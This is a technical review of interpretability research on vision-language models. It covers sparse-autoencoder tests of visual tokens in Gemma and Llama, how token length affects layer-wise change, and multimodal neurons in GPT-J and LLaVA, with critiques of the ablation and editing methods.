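A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a vector from one layer into a longer list of numbers, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. This list is usually 10 to 100 times as long as the original vector, according to Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. The decoder holds a fixed direction for each feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its number in the list. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, with a penalty for activating many features. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "terms and concepts related to birds", based on the texts that activate it.

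If a visual token consists of directions that text also uses at that layer, the SAE should rebuild it accurately from a few features. Venhoff and colleagues measure the accuracy with the average squared error over an image's N visual tokens:

`E_l = (1/N) Σ_i |v_i − SAE_l(v_i)|²`

Here v_i is the visual token at position i in layer l, and SAE_l(v_i) is its rebuilt version. Their second measure is the share of the SAE's d features that are active for an average visual token:

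`S_l = (1/N) Σ_i (number of features active for v_i) / d`

An SAE with only two features, "dog" with the direction (1, 0, 0) and "grass" with (0, 1, 0), can reconstruct (3, 2, 0) perfectly. Its best reconstruction of (3, 0, 4) is (3, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16, because no feature covers the third direction.

The share of active features matters because an SAE with thousands of features can often approximate an unfamiliar vector by combining many unrelated features. A low reconstruction error is therefore better evidence when the visual token activates about as few features as text does. Even then, those features may not match the image, so a third test has to compare their descriptions with what the image shows.

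### Convergence near layer 18 in Gemma

Venhoff and colleagues ran all three tests on their LiMBeR-style model, in which one linear map connects CLIP ViT-L/14 to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. They took the SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2b. The instruction-tuned version they used differs slightly, but any mismatch affects the text vectors too.

The model handles images reasonably well for its size. It answers 72.6% of the yes-or-no questions in POPE correctly, compared with 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5. However, it scores only 39.6 on GQA, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5.

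They measured the error and the share of active features on 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, each with an image, a question and an answer. They also made a text-only version of each example, which opens with "Consider the following information:", gives the answer, and then asks the question. This baseline puts the relevant content of the image into words, so it indicates what the SAEs do when Gemma receives similar information as text.

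They tested the descriptions on 1,000 examples. First they discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data, since these are hard to interpret. They then took the three most active features across all of an image's visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

In early layers, the SAEs reconstruct visual tokens poorly and activate many features. In the middle-to-late layers, the reconstruction error and the share of active features fall, while the rate of matching descriptions rises steeply. All three measures converge around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the visual representations are fully mapped onto language features at that point and misaligned with them in earlier layers.

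"Fully" is too strong for the third test, which counts an image as a success if a single feature fits at one of its 256 visual tokens, even if none fits at the other 255. The paper also doesn't report how often the descriptions would match a different image, so we don't know how many matches are due to chance, though chance alone probably wouldn't produce such a steep rise.

### Other language models and image encoders

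Kravets and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same training data, a linear connector and frozen models. They used CLIP and two image encoders trained without text, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, visual tokens again became text-like only in later layers. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the curves for images and text met only near the end of the network.

Visual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not show this convergence. Their reconstruction error and share of active features stayed high in every layer, and their rate of matching descriptions stayed low. The late convergence seen in Gemma therefore does not hold for every frozen language model. Llama could still answer questions about images, so a frozen language model can evidently use visual tokens that an SAE trained on its text never reconstructs well.

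Kravets and colleagues then trained the linear map to produce tokens that the SAEs could rebuild, in a method they call VISTA. It adds the SAE error, averaged over a chosen set of layers, to the usual text loss:

`loss = text loss + mean over chosen layers of E_l`

With this loss, visual tokens matched text in error and sparsity from the first layer in all three language models. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the rate of matching descriptions roughly tripled. The added loss usually lowered benchmark scores slightly for Gemma-2-2B, improved most of them for Llama, and had mixed effects for Gemma-2-9B.

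A linear map can give early layers something that resembles text features, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a map. Some of the lower error may come from the connector making its vectors shorter, which can reduce squared error by itself, but shorter vectors alone wouldn't explain the better descriptions.

The encoder also affects where a feature appears. In the Gemma-2-2B models trained with VISTA, Kravets and colleagues took strongly active features whose descriptions named an object in the image and checked whether the visual token where each feature was most active lay inside that object's bounding box. It did for 92.7% of these features with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP. In one CLIP example, the "cat" feature was active at a patch some distance from the cat. This makes Venhoff and colleagues' result weaker evidence about individual patches, since they used CLIP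 and scored whole images.

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. In 100 COCO images, they subtracted an object's SAE direction from the visual tokens of the patches inside its bounding box. In a second test, they added the direction for a different object. The table gives the number of failures per 100 images with Gemma-2-2B.

| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary training | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary training | Replacement, VISTA |
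|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 88 | 4 | 97 | 13 |
| I-JEPA | 74 | 67 | 71 | 36 |
| CLIP | 67 | 78 | 78 | 89 |

The paper presents the improvement as causal evidence that visual tokens share the features of text. That seems right for DINOv2 trained with VISTA, but the added loss made both edits less successful for CLIP.

The columns for ordinary training are more relevant to LiMBeR. In those columns, most objects were still named after the matching text direction was removed, much as most real objects were after the edits of Jiang and colleagues. The visual tokens may represent objects mainly along other directions, or patches outside the box may contain enough information to name the object, which is particularly plausible for CLIP.

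### Separate cones, shared weights

Shukor and Cord compared images and text inside frozen language models without using SAEs. Most of their results come from Vicuna-7B with a transformer connector, not a linear map. The image encoder in their main single-task models is a ViT trained without captions to classify images.

Shukor and Cord averaged each example's visual tokens into one vector and its text tokens into another, then computed the cosine similarity between these averages. Images were similar to other images, and texts to other texts, but the similarity between images and texts was much lower, about 0.1 in the single-task Vicuna model and 0.15 in LLaVA-1.5-4. Each kind of input therefore occupies its own narrow cone, a small range of directions, and the cones remain separate in deep layers. Shukor and Cord conclude that the model never completely translates images into text tokens.

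Averaging makes the cones look narrower than they are for individual tokens. The effect was weaker when the researchers used the median similarity between pairs of tokens, and they note that some tokens contribute to it more than others. Separate cones are also compatible with the LatentLens matches, since a component shared within each group is enough to keep the groups apart.

Shukor and Cord found that images and text became more similar with depth when they compared only the most similar pair of tokens from each example. In the single-task models, the average similarity across all pairs showed no such increase. Shukor and Cord suggest that not every visual token is aligned with text, or needs to be.

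The similarity is much higher inside the blocks, before their outputs join the residual stream. It reaches about 0.45 in the single-task model and 0.58 in LLaVA-1.5-4, with the highest values after attention. Layer norms bring the two kinds of token to comparable lengths, and the blocks then compute fairly similar additions for both. Shukor and Cord call the result implicit multimodal alignment, because no term in the training loss targets it. They think each block moves the two cones slightly towards each other. However, a block's outputs may share a component whatever the input, so the high similarity may not depend on the image's content.

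They also tested whether images and text rely on the same weights. They used Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size and the strength of the activity reaching it, and kept the highest-scoring 70% or 50% of weights for each dataset. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. In the single-task models, the weights selected for GQA had an overlap of 0.69 with those for another set of image questions, 0.67 with those for audio, and 0.65 with those for caption text alone. In the LLaVA variants, the overlap was about 0.6 between images and text, 0.95 between image datasets, and 0.87 between text datasets.

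These numbers should be compared with the overlap between random selections, which would be 0.54 for two that each keep 70% of the weights and 0.33 for two that each keep half. Wanda also favours large weights for every kind of input, which raises the overlap further. Pruning tests are more convincing because they measure what the selected weights can do. Shukor and Cord pruned OPT-6.7B to only the weights selected for all of several kinds of input, and tested it on ten image, video and audio tasks.

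| Weights removed from OPT | Average over ten tasks | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.71 | 132.83 |
| 50%, chosen separately for each task | 51.32 | 126.81 |
| 47%, one choice for all tasks | 39.34 | 106.77 |
| 47%, at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The common selection also did much better than keeping the largest weights, so the activity that the inputs produce matters. Selections made from caption text worked nearly as well for images as selections made from the images themselves, especially in OPT and Llama 2. A frozen language model therefore seems to process images largely with the weights it uses for text. The model may still use different features for images and text, though, because the same matrix can respond to many directions.

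Shukor and Cord also found that models scored better on multimodal benchmarks, and hallucinated less, when visual tokens at the input were more similar to text tokens inside the model. This held across checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5-4 and across four LLaVA variants. But training both improves the scores and raises the similarity, so the comparison across checkpoints can't show whether similarity causes the better scores. The other comparison includes only four variants, which also differ in connector and training.

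### Why do visual tokens change so little?

In the frozen models that Krojer and colleagues studied, a visual token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, while a text token's often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. Shukor and Cord saw the same contrast in frozen Vicuna, and *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that image tokens settle early in six vision-language models while text tokens keep changing. But in Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity for visual tokens falls from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers.

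The length of the visual tokens offers a simple explanation. Because of the layer norms, a block's output is about as large for a long vector as for a short one, so adding it turns the long one less. Suppose that the output has length 5 and is at right angles to the token. The cosine similarity between the token before and after the addition is

`length 10: 10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89`

`length 100: 100 / √(100² + 5²) = 0.999`

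The difference grows over many additions. After 16 additions of length 5, all at right angles to the token and to one another, the shorter token's similarity to its original direction is 0.45, while the longer token's is 0.98. These values are similar to those measured for text and images, although real additions vary in length and are not always at right angles.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, derive the general version. If an addition of length C makes an angle φ with a token h, the token turns by an angle θ given by

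`tan θ = C sin φ / (|h| + C cos φ)`

A longer token turns less if C and φ are about the same for visual and text tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check of this assumption in PaliGemma, which has a linear connector but a language model trained on images. In most layers, visual and text tokens changed by broadly similar absolute amounts. The main exceptions were layer 7 and the last layer, where text tokens changed much more.

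Li and colleagues looked for the predicted effect in several vision-language models whose language models had been fine-tuned. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, visual tokens are about 37 and 66 times as long as word embeddings, and they change direction much more slowly than text tokens. In Kimi-VL and models of the GLM family, the ratio is closer to 6, and visual and text tokens change direction at more similar rates. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

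Li and colleagues ran a better test by changing the length of the visual token vectors. They trained LLaVA-type models with an extra layer norm after the connector, so that visual tokens started at about the length of word embeddings. The tokens then changed more from layer to layer, at rates closer to those of text. The difference was already visible in the first stage of training, when the standard LLaVA recipe updates only the connector, so it probably doesn't depend on fine-tuning the language model.

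It is less clear whether the extra change is useful. LLaVA-1.5 became worse at understanding images when Fan and colleagues scaled its visual tokens down, whereas the layer norm that Li and colleagues added raised the average score of a model based on Llama-3.2-3B from 59.0 to 62.0. Li and colleagues trained their models with the shorter tokens, so the connector and the language model could adapt. Part of the gain must come from fine-tuning's changes to the language model, because its score on MMLU, a test with no images, rose from 45.2 to 53.2, which couldn't have happened if the model were frozen. With Qwen2.5-7B, the layer norm lowered some image scores until Li and colleagues corrected for very small gradients.

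Ovis 2.5 seems to be a counterexample. The entries in its table of visual vectors have an average length of 64, compared with 1.38 for word embeddings, yet its visual and text tokens change at nearly the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that using a fixed visual vocabulary prevents the problem. A simpler explanation may be that Ovis averages these entries to make each visual token, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. For example, an equal mixture of 100 entries of length 64, all at right angles to one another, would have a length of 6.4. Measuring the mixed tokens would settle this, but Li and colleagues report only the lengths of the table entries.

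Caption training may favour visual tokens with large norms. Shukor and Cord found that these norms grew considerably during the training of a connector for frozen Vicuna. This fits the suggestion that a connector can keep its output readable in deep layers by producing long vectors, which makes it harder for the layers to change their direction, although it doesn't show that training increases the norms for that reason.

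If the layers barely change visual tokens, much of the computation on them may be unnecessary. Shukor and Cord tested this in LLaVA-1.5 and in a single-task model by skipping the MLP for some visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. Attention still operated at every position, so text tokens could still attend to the visual tokens that skipped the MLP. MLPs hold almost two thirds of the language model's weights, so skipping them saves a lot of computation. In the more detailed results, scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of tokens skipped, although Shukor and Cord describe the loss in performance as slight.

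Shanbhag and colleagues replaced all of PaliGemma's visual tokens in layers 15–17 with their versions from layers 2–4. They measured the change in the output with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of word probabilities are identical. It averaged 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 when they did the same to text tokens. They take this as proof that visual tokens hardly change. But by layer 15 of 18, the text positions may already contain the image information needed for the answer, in which case even a large change to the visual tokens would have little effect. The divergence was higher, at 0.89, when they put early visual tokens into the middle layers. The comparison with text is also uneven, because replacing text tokens overwrites the position that produces the answer.

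### Layer 18 or the input?

Venhoff and colleagues find that visual tokens fit Gemma's language features only from about layer 18, whereas LatentLens finds words that fit them from the input onwards. These results may be compatible, because visual tokens change little between layers in the models Krojer and colleagues studied. If the same is true in Gemma, the fall in SAE error must come mainly from differences between the SAEs, each of which was trained on its own layer's representations of text.

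In the Mid-Layer Leap, visual tokens at the input are closest to text from the middle layers. An SAE trained on the first layer's text would fit them badly even if they already contained meaningful language features, because those features belong to a later layer. At deeper layers, the text vectors would come to resemble the visual tokens. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the leap in Venhoff and colleagues' model. The depths also don't match very well, because in OLMo and Qwen2 with SigLIP the closest text comes from proportionally earlier layers than layer 18 of 26.

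The SAE error may instead mostly measure length. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt (3, 0, 4) as (3, 0, 0), with an error of 16. If the token is ten times as long, (30, 0, 40), the error is 1,600, although the SAE misses the same 64% of the squared length. Venhoff and colleagues don't divide the error by the token's squared length, so long visual tokens would look badly aligned even if the SAE captured their direction as well as it does for text. Text vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and the SAEs for later layers learned from those longer vectors, so the gap could close without any change in what the visual tokens represent.

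Length can also affect the share of active features, because in common SAE designs a feature becomes active when its score passes a fixed threshold, and a longer vector pushes more scores past it. Two of the three measures therefore aren't independent evidence of alignment. Length might also help explain the failure in Llama-3.1. Some of the longest visual tokens that Krojer and colleagues found were in Llama 3, where LatentLens still gave fitting words. Their models had a different connector, so this is only a possibility.

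The steep rise in matching descriptions is harder to explain by vector length. Making a vector longer raises the scores of "dog" and "bicycle" together, so it shouldn't by itself favor the right description. This is therefore the best evidence that something other than length changes by layer 18. The rise could come from a real change in the visual tokens or from a mismatch between those tokens and the early SAEs.

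One could separate these explanations by applying the layer 18 SAE to visual tokens at the input, after scaling them to the usual length of text vectors at layer 18. If the descriptions already fit, the relevant features were there from the start. Scaling the visual tokens at every layer to the usual length of that layer's text vectors would show how much of the original curve came from length.

A visual token can have structure even when text features fit it poorly. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a multimodal model's activations, including those for images. Replacing all the model's image tokens with the SAEs' reconstructions lowered accuracy on visual questions only slightly. The language model was fine-tuned rather than frozen, but the result shows that a sparse set of features can describe visual tokens well when the SAE has learned from images.

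LatentLens also needs less agreement between visual and text vectors than the SAE does. Even its better matches often have a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so about 16% of the visual token's squared length lies along the matched text vector. That can be enough to retrieve a fitting word. The SAE has to reconstruct the other 84% as well, and its error will stay high if much of that lies in directions that text doesn't use at that layer.

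## Which neurons turn image content into words?

A sparse autoencoder can show that a visual token contains a direction for "horse" at some layer, but not which part of the language model added it. One possible source is multimodal neurons, which are MLP units that respond to image content and promote related words. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for them in GPT-J, using LiMBeR with BEIT.

### What does one unit add?

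An active MLP unit adds its fixed vector of output weights, w, to the residual stream, scaled by its activity, a. If we ignore the later layers and the final layer norm, the unit changes the logit of a word t by

`change in logit = a · (u_t · w)`

where u_t is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose that w = (2, −1), "horse" has the row (1, 0) and "the" has the row (0, 1). An activity of 3 raises "horse" by 6 and lowers "the" by 3, and an activity of 6 doubles both changes. As long as the activity is positive, the order of the words stays the same. One can therefore multiply w by the unembedding matrix and list the words the unit favours without giving the model any input. This is the logit lens applied to a vector of weights instead of a visual token.

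Unit 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J decodes to "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Unit 9058 in layer 12 decodes to "swimming", "fishes" and "water". Schwettmann and colleagues found that unit 9058 is most active on regions of water in many scenes.

LiMBeR never changes GPT-J's weights, so the input weights and output vectors of both units were fixed before the model received any image. Training the matrix could only change which visual tokens reach these units. If a photograph of a horse activates unit 2019, the matrix and the earlier layers must together produce a vector that matches a pattern GPT-J learned from text.

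The decoded words are only a rough guide to what a unit does at an image position. The unit adds its vector to a patch, later layers can change that vector, and an attention head has to carry the information to the position where GPT-J writes the caption. The decoding shows what a unit would promote if its output went straight to the unembedding matrix, though the paper describes the units as injecting text into the next-token prediction.

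### Finding the units behind a caption

Testing each of GPT-J's 458,752 units by switching it off would take 458,752 runs per image. Schwettmann and colleagues instead estimate the effects with a gradient. For a unit at one patch, the score is

`g = z · ∂y_c / ∂z`

Here z is the unit's input just before the GELU function, and y_c is the logit of a caption word c. The gradient gives the change in y_c for a small change in z. Multiplying it by z estimates how much y_c would drop if z were set to zero, where GELU also outputs zero. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units.

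The estimate is less accurate where GELU is curved. If the rest of the model responded linearly, the score would be about 11% too high at z = 2 and would have the wrong sign at z = −1. Strongly active units matter most for the ranking, so this error is probably minor. Nonlinearity in the rest of the model is a bigger problem, especially when many units change at once. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic.

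The word c is the first noun in GPT-J's own caption, chosen because earlier caption words influence it less than they influence later nouns. For each image, the 100 highest-scoring units were each decoded into their ten most probable tokens. A unit counted as interpretable if at least seven of its ten tokens were English dictionary words of three or more letters. About half of the units passed, but this filter doesn't check whether the words fit the image.

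The supplement lists the top 20 unit-patch combinations for each of seven images. In one list, most units decode to words such as "rivers", "swimming", "ocean" and "docks". Another list contains units for birds, aircraft, boats, insect larvae and whales, all at the same patch. These can't all match what the patch shows, so the noun GPT-J produces probably depends on the sum of many units that are each only partly right.

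Some units don't seem to represent any particular content. Unit 15864 in layer 9, which decodes to tokens such as "lihood" and "Advertisements", appears in the lists for five of the seven images. Its high score means it affects the first noun, but it may do something most captions need, whatever the image shows.

### Do the words and the active patches fit the image?

Schwettmann and colleagues scored the words decoded from the interpretable units on 1,000 COCO images. For the baseline, they paired the images with units at random, so it uses the same kind of word lists.

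| Text compared with the image or its captions | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words from randomly paired units | 21.74 | .3627 |
| Words from the image's own units | 23.43 | .3848 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | .5251 |

The units score almost as high as the captions on CLIPScore, but the table gives the best score among each image's units, while each image has only one caption. Picking the best of many lists raises the score even when the lists are unrelated to the image, which probably explains why this baseline is higher than the 19.22 for random tokens in the nearest-token test. The captions are also a low standard, since GPT-J often describes BEIT's images wrongly. On both measures, the units score about a quarter of the way from the baseline to nouns from human captions, which score 27.89 and .4470. This is still clearly better than chance, unlike the result for the visual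 tokens at the input.

They also tested whether the units respond to the right part of the image. They arranged each unit's activity over the 196 patches as a 14 × 14 map, enlarged it to the size of the image, and kept the regions above the 95th percentile of activity. They compared this mask with the object's outline in COCO by dividing the area in both by the area in either. In all 12 object categories, the multimodal neurons' masks matched the object better than those of random units from the same layers.

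In eight example images, the overlap with the object ranges from 0.13 to 0.68 for the combined mask of the top units and from 0.06 to 0.68 for individual units. For one image whose top units decode to words about riding and herds, the overlap is 0.36 for unit 2019 and 0.68 for the combined mask. The units evidently locate objects only loosely, though the coarse grid makes a close fit impossible for small objects.

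A unit could pass this test by responding to any prominent object. To check for this, Schwettmann and colleagues selected, for each of ten ImageNet classes, the 20 interpretable units that most often ranked among the top 100. On new images, these units were most active for their own class. The interpretable units are therefore unlikely to respond to prominent objects in general, but the check did not include the uninterpretable half of the units.

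### What happens when the units are switched off?

The ablation experiment switched off the highest-scoring units for each COCO validation image in steps, up to 6,400 units (about 1.4% of GPT-J's total). This reduced the probability of the original caption noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units from the same layers had hardly any effect.

The captions changed as well. This is what happened to one that originally read "a man surfing on a wave":

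| Units switched off | Top units | Top interpretable units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | unchanged | unchanged |
| 800 | a man in a kayak | a surfer riding a wave | unchanged |
| 3,200 | a girl in a red dress | a girl in a red dress | unchanged |
| 6,400 | a girl in the water | a girl in a dress | unchanged |

The model still produces fluent English, so the ablation doesn't simply break it. Some of the image content also survives. "A dog with a cat" became "a tiger and a tiger" with 800 units removed and "a tiger" with 6,400 removed. The removed units may have helped GPT-J distinguish between animals, while other parts of the model still encoded that the picture showed an animal.

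The 80% drop is good evidence that a small share of GPT-J's units strongly affects the caption noun, but weaker evidence that these units translate images into words. Schwettmann and colleagues selected the units by their estimated effect on the noun's logit and then measured their effect on the same noun's probability, so the result mainly confirms that the estimate works. This method would also select units that help GPT-J produce nouns of any kind.

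Random units are a weak control because most units have little effect on any given word. Switching off the top units for a different image would be more informative. If removing units selected for a cake made the word "dog" disappear from the output just as often, the units selected for the dog would not be specific to dogs.

The numbers also refer to different groups of units. The decoding test covers the interpretable half of the top 100 units, whereas the largest ablation removes 6,400 units, including uninterpretable ones. Captions also changed substantially when Schwettmann and colleagues removed only interpretable units, so the uninterpretable ones can't account for the whole effect. But the researchers don't state whether they switched units off only at image positions. If they also did so at text positions, part of the effect could come from damage to ordinary language processing.

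### Do the units lie in early or late layers?

Most of the top-scoring units in GPT-J lie in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Schwettmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the model translates images into language in its earlier layers.

However, the score is biased towards early layers. A unit at an image position can affect the caption only if a later attention block carries its effect to the text. A unit in layer 5 has 23 later layers in which this can happen, one in layer 25 has three, and one in the last layer has none, so it can't affect the caption. The score should therefore fall towards the end of the model even if late units at image positions represent the image as well as early ones do.

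*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite pattern using a different method. It scores units at the last position, where the model is about to write a noun, by their direct contribution from the formula above, a · (u_t · w). In both the fine-tuned LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which has a frozen language model, the top units were mostly in higher layers. This score has a built-in bias too, because it leaves out a unit's effects through later layers.

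For a photograph of a church, the unit that Pan and colleagues' method ranks highest in each model decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The units chosen by the gradient method decode to fragments such as "dex" and "igung". This comparison favours Pan and colleagues' method, though they present the result as an advantage of it. Their score is high only when a unit's output vector points towards the noun's row in the unembedding matrix, so the top units are bound to decode to that noun or something close to it.

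Their scores for how well the decoded words match the noun have the same problem, and the BERTScore results are also hard to trust. In InstructBLIP, units chosen only for high activity score 0.626, compared with 0.726 for Pan and colleagues' units, even though the active units in the church example decode to emoticons and pieces of code.

Their other tests are less circular. They took five images with the same noun and counted how many of the top 100 units all five had in common. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, it was mostly under 10% and under 30%, respectively. The same late units therefore tend to contribute to a noun whatever the picture looks like. Units that help write the word "church" once the model has selected it would be expected to behave this way, and they might also help write it when the input is text.

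The early and late units could serve different functions. Units at the image positions may change what the visual tokens contain, and units at the last position may turn the information that arrives there into a particular word. The results fit this division, but neither study tested both groups together.

### Editing a word in the output weights

A unit's output vector is the same for every image, so changing that vector should change what the unit promotes for all of them. Pan and colleagues first added random noise to the output weights of a noun's five top units in LLaVA and had the model caption a picture of a tree against a blue sky. With noise in the units for "sky" or "leaves", the caption was fairly fluent but lacked that word, while noise in the units for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish. Adding noise to five random units did not change the caption.

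They then replaced the noise with a calculated edit. To turn "cat" into "clock", they looked for a new output vector w' that minimises

`loss = a · (w' · u_cat − w' · u_clock) + β · |w' − w|`

The first part gets smaller the more the unit promotes "clock" over "cat", and the second part keeps the new vector close to the old one. After the edit, InstructBLIP's caption changed from "a white cat sleeping in a tree" to "a white clock sleeping in a tree".

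The caption still describes the clock as sleeping, so the edit seems to change the noun the model writes rather than what it has recognised. Other edits also changed the rest of the caption. When the target was "iPhone", InstructBLIP described a phone sitting on a tree stump, perhaps because the model adjusts later words to fit the noun it has just written.

In LLaVA, an edit made with one photograph of a bird also worked on another and left the caption of a river unchanged. Pan and colleagues conclude that the edited neurons play a decisive role in turning image features into text. The edit is effective, but it acts at the end of that process. It would probably also change "bird" to "cat" in some texts without images, since the model uses the same weights to process text alone. An edit that changed the output only when an image was present would be better evidence that these neurons have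 a special role in vision.

### Which units depend on the object?

A more direct way to find units for an object is to remove the object from the image and see which units change. Sato and Takagi (2025) did this in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, using a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-7B. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained only a single linear layer, with the image encoder and language model frozen. If the Llama 2 version follows the same recipe, Sato and Takagi's study is closer to LiMBeR than Pan and colleagues' is, although the original MiniGPT-4's image encoder, unlike BEIT, learned from captions.

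Sato and Takagi erased an object, such as a bear, from an image using inpainting, which fills in part of an image to match its surroundings. They selected the units that were much more active at an image position with the bear than without it, then kept those with a high gradient score for the word "bear". The method requires an image whose caption mentions the object before the erasure but not after it. They found 90 suitable cases, three for each of 30 objects.

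The test added random noise to the units' activity at the image positions. It measured how often the object disappeared from the caption and how often captions of other images still named their own objects. The other two methods supplied the same number of units for comparison.

| Source of the units | Target object disappeared | Other objects remained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues' score | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
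| Pan and colleagues' score | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |
| Sato and Takagi's two filters | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

The gradient score alone removes the target nearly as well as the two filters do, but it also disrupts most other objects. This test is close to the control missing from the GPT-J study, and it suggests that the gradient score selects many units needed for captions in general. Unit 15864 in GPT-J looks like one of them. Comparing the image with and without the object would tend to exclude this unit, because it would be active in both cases.

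Most of Pan and colleagues' units were in the last layer, where noise at image positions can't reach the caption, and Pan and colleagues had designed their score for the last position in the text. This explains the units' low score more simply than Sato and Takagi's suggestion that the units aren't strongly related to any specific knowledge. Sato and Takagi also averaged the gradient scores over all image positions, which may have weakened that method too, since 19 of the top 20 entries for one image in GPT-J came from a single patch.

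The noise was also very strong, with a standard deviation of 40, 80 or 120, whereas Sato and Takagi set the thresholds for a relevant difference in activity by hand at about 0.8 to 2.5. Activity that far outside the normal range can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with a unit's usual role. For instance, adding noise to the gradient-based units turned one caption into a long row of the letter R. Setting the units to their activity in the inpainted image would be a cleaner test.

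The decoded words from this model are harder to interpret than "horses" and "ponies". One of the units for pizza decodes to "bread" and "Baker", but two others mostly promote "p" or "P". Llama 2 probably splits "pizza" into pieces, the first of which begins with "p", so these two units may help produce that first piece rather than represent the food.

### Do the same units respond to text?

The term "multimodal neuron" can be misleading because researchers use it in two ways. Earlier research on CLIP used it for neurons that respond both to pictures of something and to text about it. Schwettmann and colleagues use it for neurons that respond to an image and promote related words, and they tested GPT-J's neurons only with images.

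Unit 2019 presumably learned to promote words about horses by being active on some texts during GPT-J's training. But it may respond to text where "horse" is a likely next word, such as the beginning of a sentence about a jockey, rather than to the word "horse" itself. Running human captions through GPT-J without images and recording the unit's activity would test this.

The closest evidence on single units comes from a fine-tuned model. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of all 352,256 MLP units of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each unit, they took the 50 examples that activated it most and checked whether, in each one, it was highly active on several visual tokens, several text tokens, or both. They classified a unit as clearly one type if more than 80% of its examples gave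 the same result.

| Type of unit | Share of all units |
|---|---|
| Clearly text | 14.2% |
| Clearly multimodal | 5.5% |
| Clearly visual | 5.4% |
| Little response to either | 5.7% |

The remaining 69% were mixed. About 19,000 units were clearly multimodal, and in the examples Xu and colleagues show, the image regions match the words. One unit responds to doughnuts in the picture and to the word "doughnuts" in the description. Multimodal units were more common in the higher layers, while visual and text units were more common in the early and middle ones.

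This doesn't quite answer the question, even for LLaVA. The model read each description after the image, so attention could bring image content to the text positions, and a unit active at the word "doughnuts" might be responding to the picture rather than the word. The text also consisted only of image descriptions, so a unit that responds to both images and other kinds of text, such as legal language, would count as visual. Xu and colleagues would need to run the text alone to separate these cases.

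GPT-4o's one-sentence explanations of the units weren't very accurate. For multimodal units, the activity predicted from the explanation had an average correlation of 0.235 with the real activity. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

The overlap in weights that Shukor and Cord measured in frozen language models doesn't show whether images and text activate the same neurons. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares individual neurons, though for reasoning rather than naming objects. It identifies the important neurons in text models solving maths problems and in vision-language models solving geometry problems with diagrams.

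*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compares two sets of directions for whole concepts in a vision-language model, one built from image positions and the other from text. At layer 13, the text direction nearest to an image direction stood for the same concept in only 4% of cases, but this rose to a third by layer 37 and two thirds by layer 53. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that multimodal units are more common in higher layers, although a direction can involve many units.

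The same paper reports that adding a concept's text direction at all 256 image positions never made the model report that concept, at any layer or strength. If GPT-J behaves the same way, a multimodal neuron can't put "horse" into a caption just by adding a horse-related text direction to the patches. However, the experiment used directions built from text inputs, which may differ from a neuron's output vector, and it doesn't establish how a frozen language model would respond. A direct test would be to add unit 2019's output vector to the patches of a picture without a horse and see whether GPT-J mentions one.

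## How does image content reach the word the model writes?

In LiMBeR, GPT-J writes the first word of the caption from the vector at "of", the last word of the prompt "A picture of". Attention has to carry the image content there, including anything that multimodal neurons have added to a patch. It may move this information directly from the patch to "of", or in several steps, through a later patch or the word "picture".

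Researchers trace the route from the image to the output word by interrupting it at chosen places and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of them have used LLaVA-1.5 or other models whose language model was trained on images, and that training may have changed which positions exchange information. There is much less evidence from frozen models. Sato and Takagi's noise test on MiniGPT-4 showed that captions depend on the image positions, but it didn't trace the route. A frozen model would have to collect information from image patches using attention heads that learned to collect it from words.

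### How local is the information about an object?

Neo and colleagues first looked for the visual tokens that LLaVA-1.5 needs to name an object. They chose COCO images with a single, fairly small target object. They kept an image only if the model named the object in the original but not after they covered the object with noise, which excludes objects that the model would guess from the scene. The image encoder then processed the whole original image. Before the language model received the visual tokens, the researchers replaced some with an average token computed from 50,000 other images.

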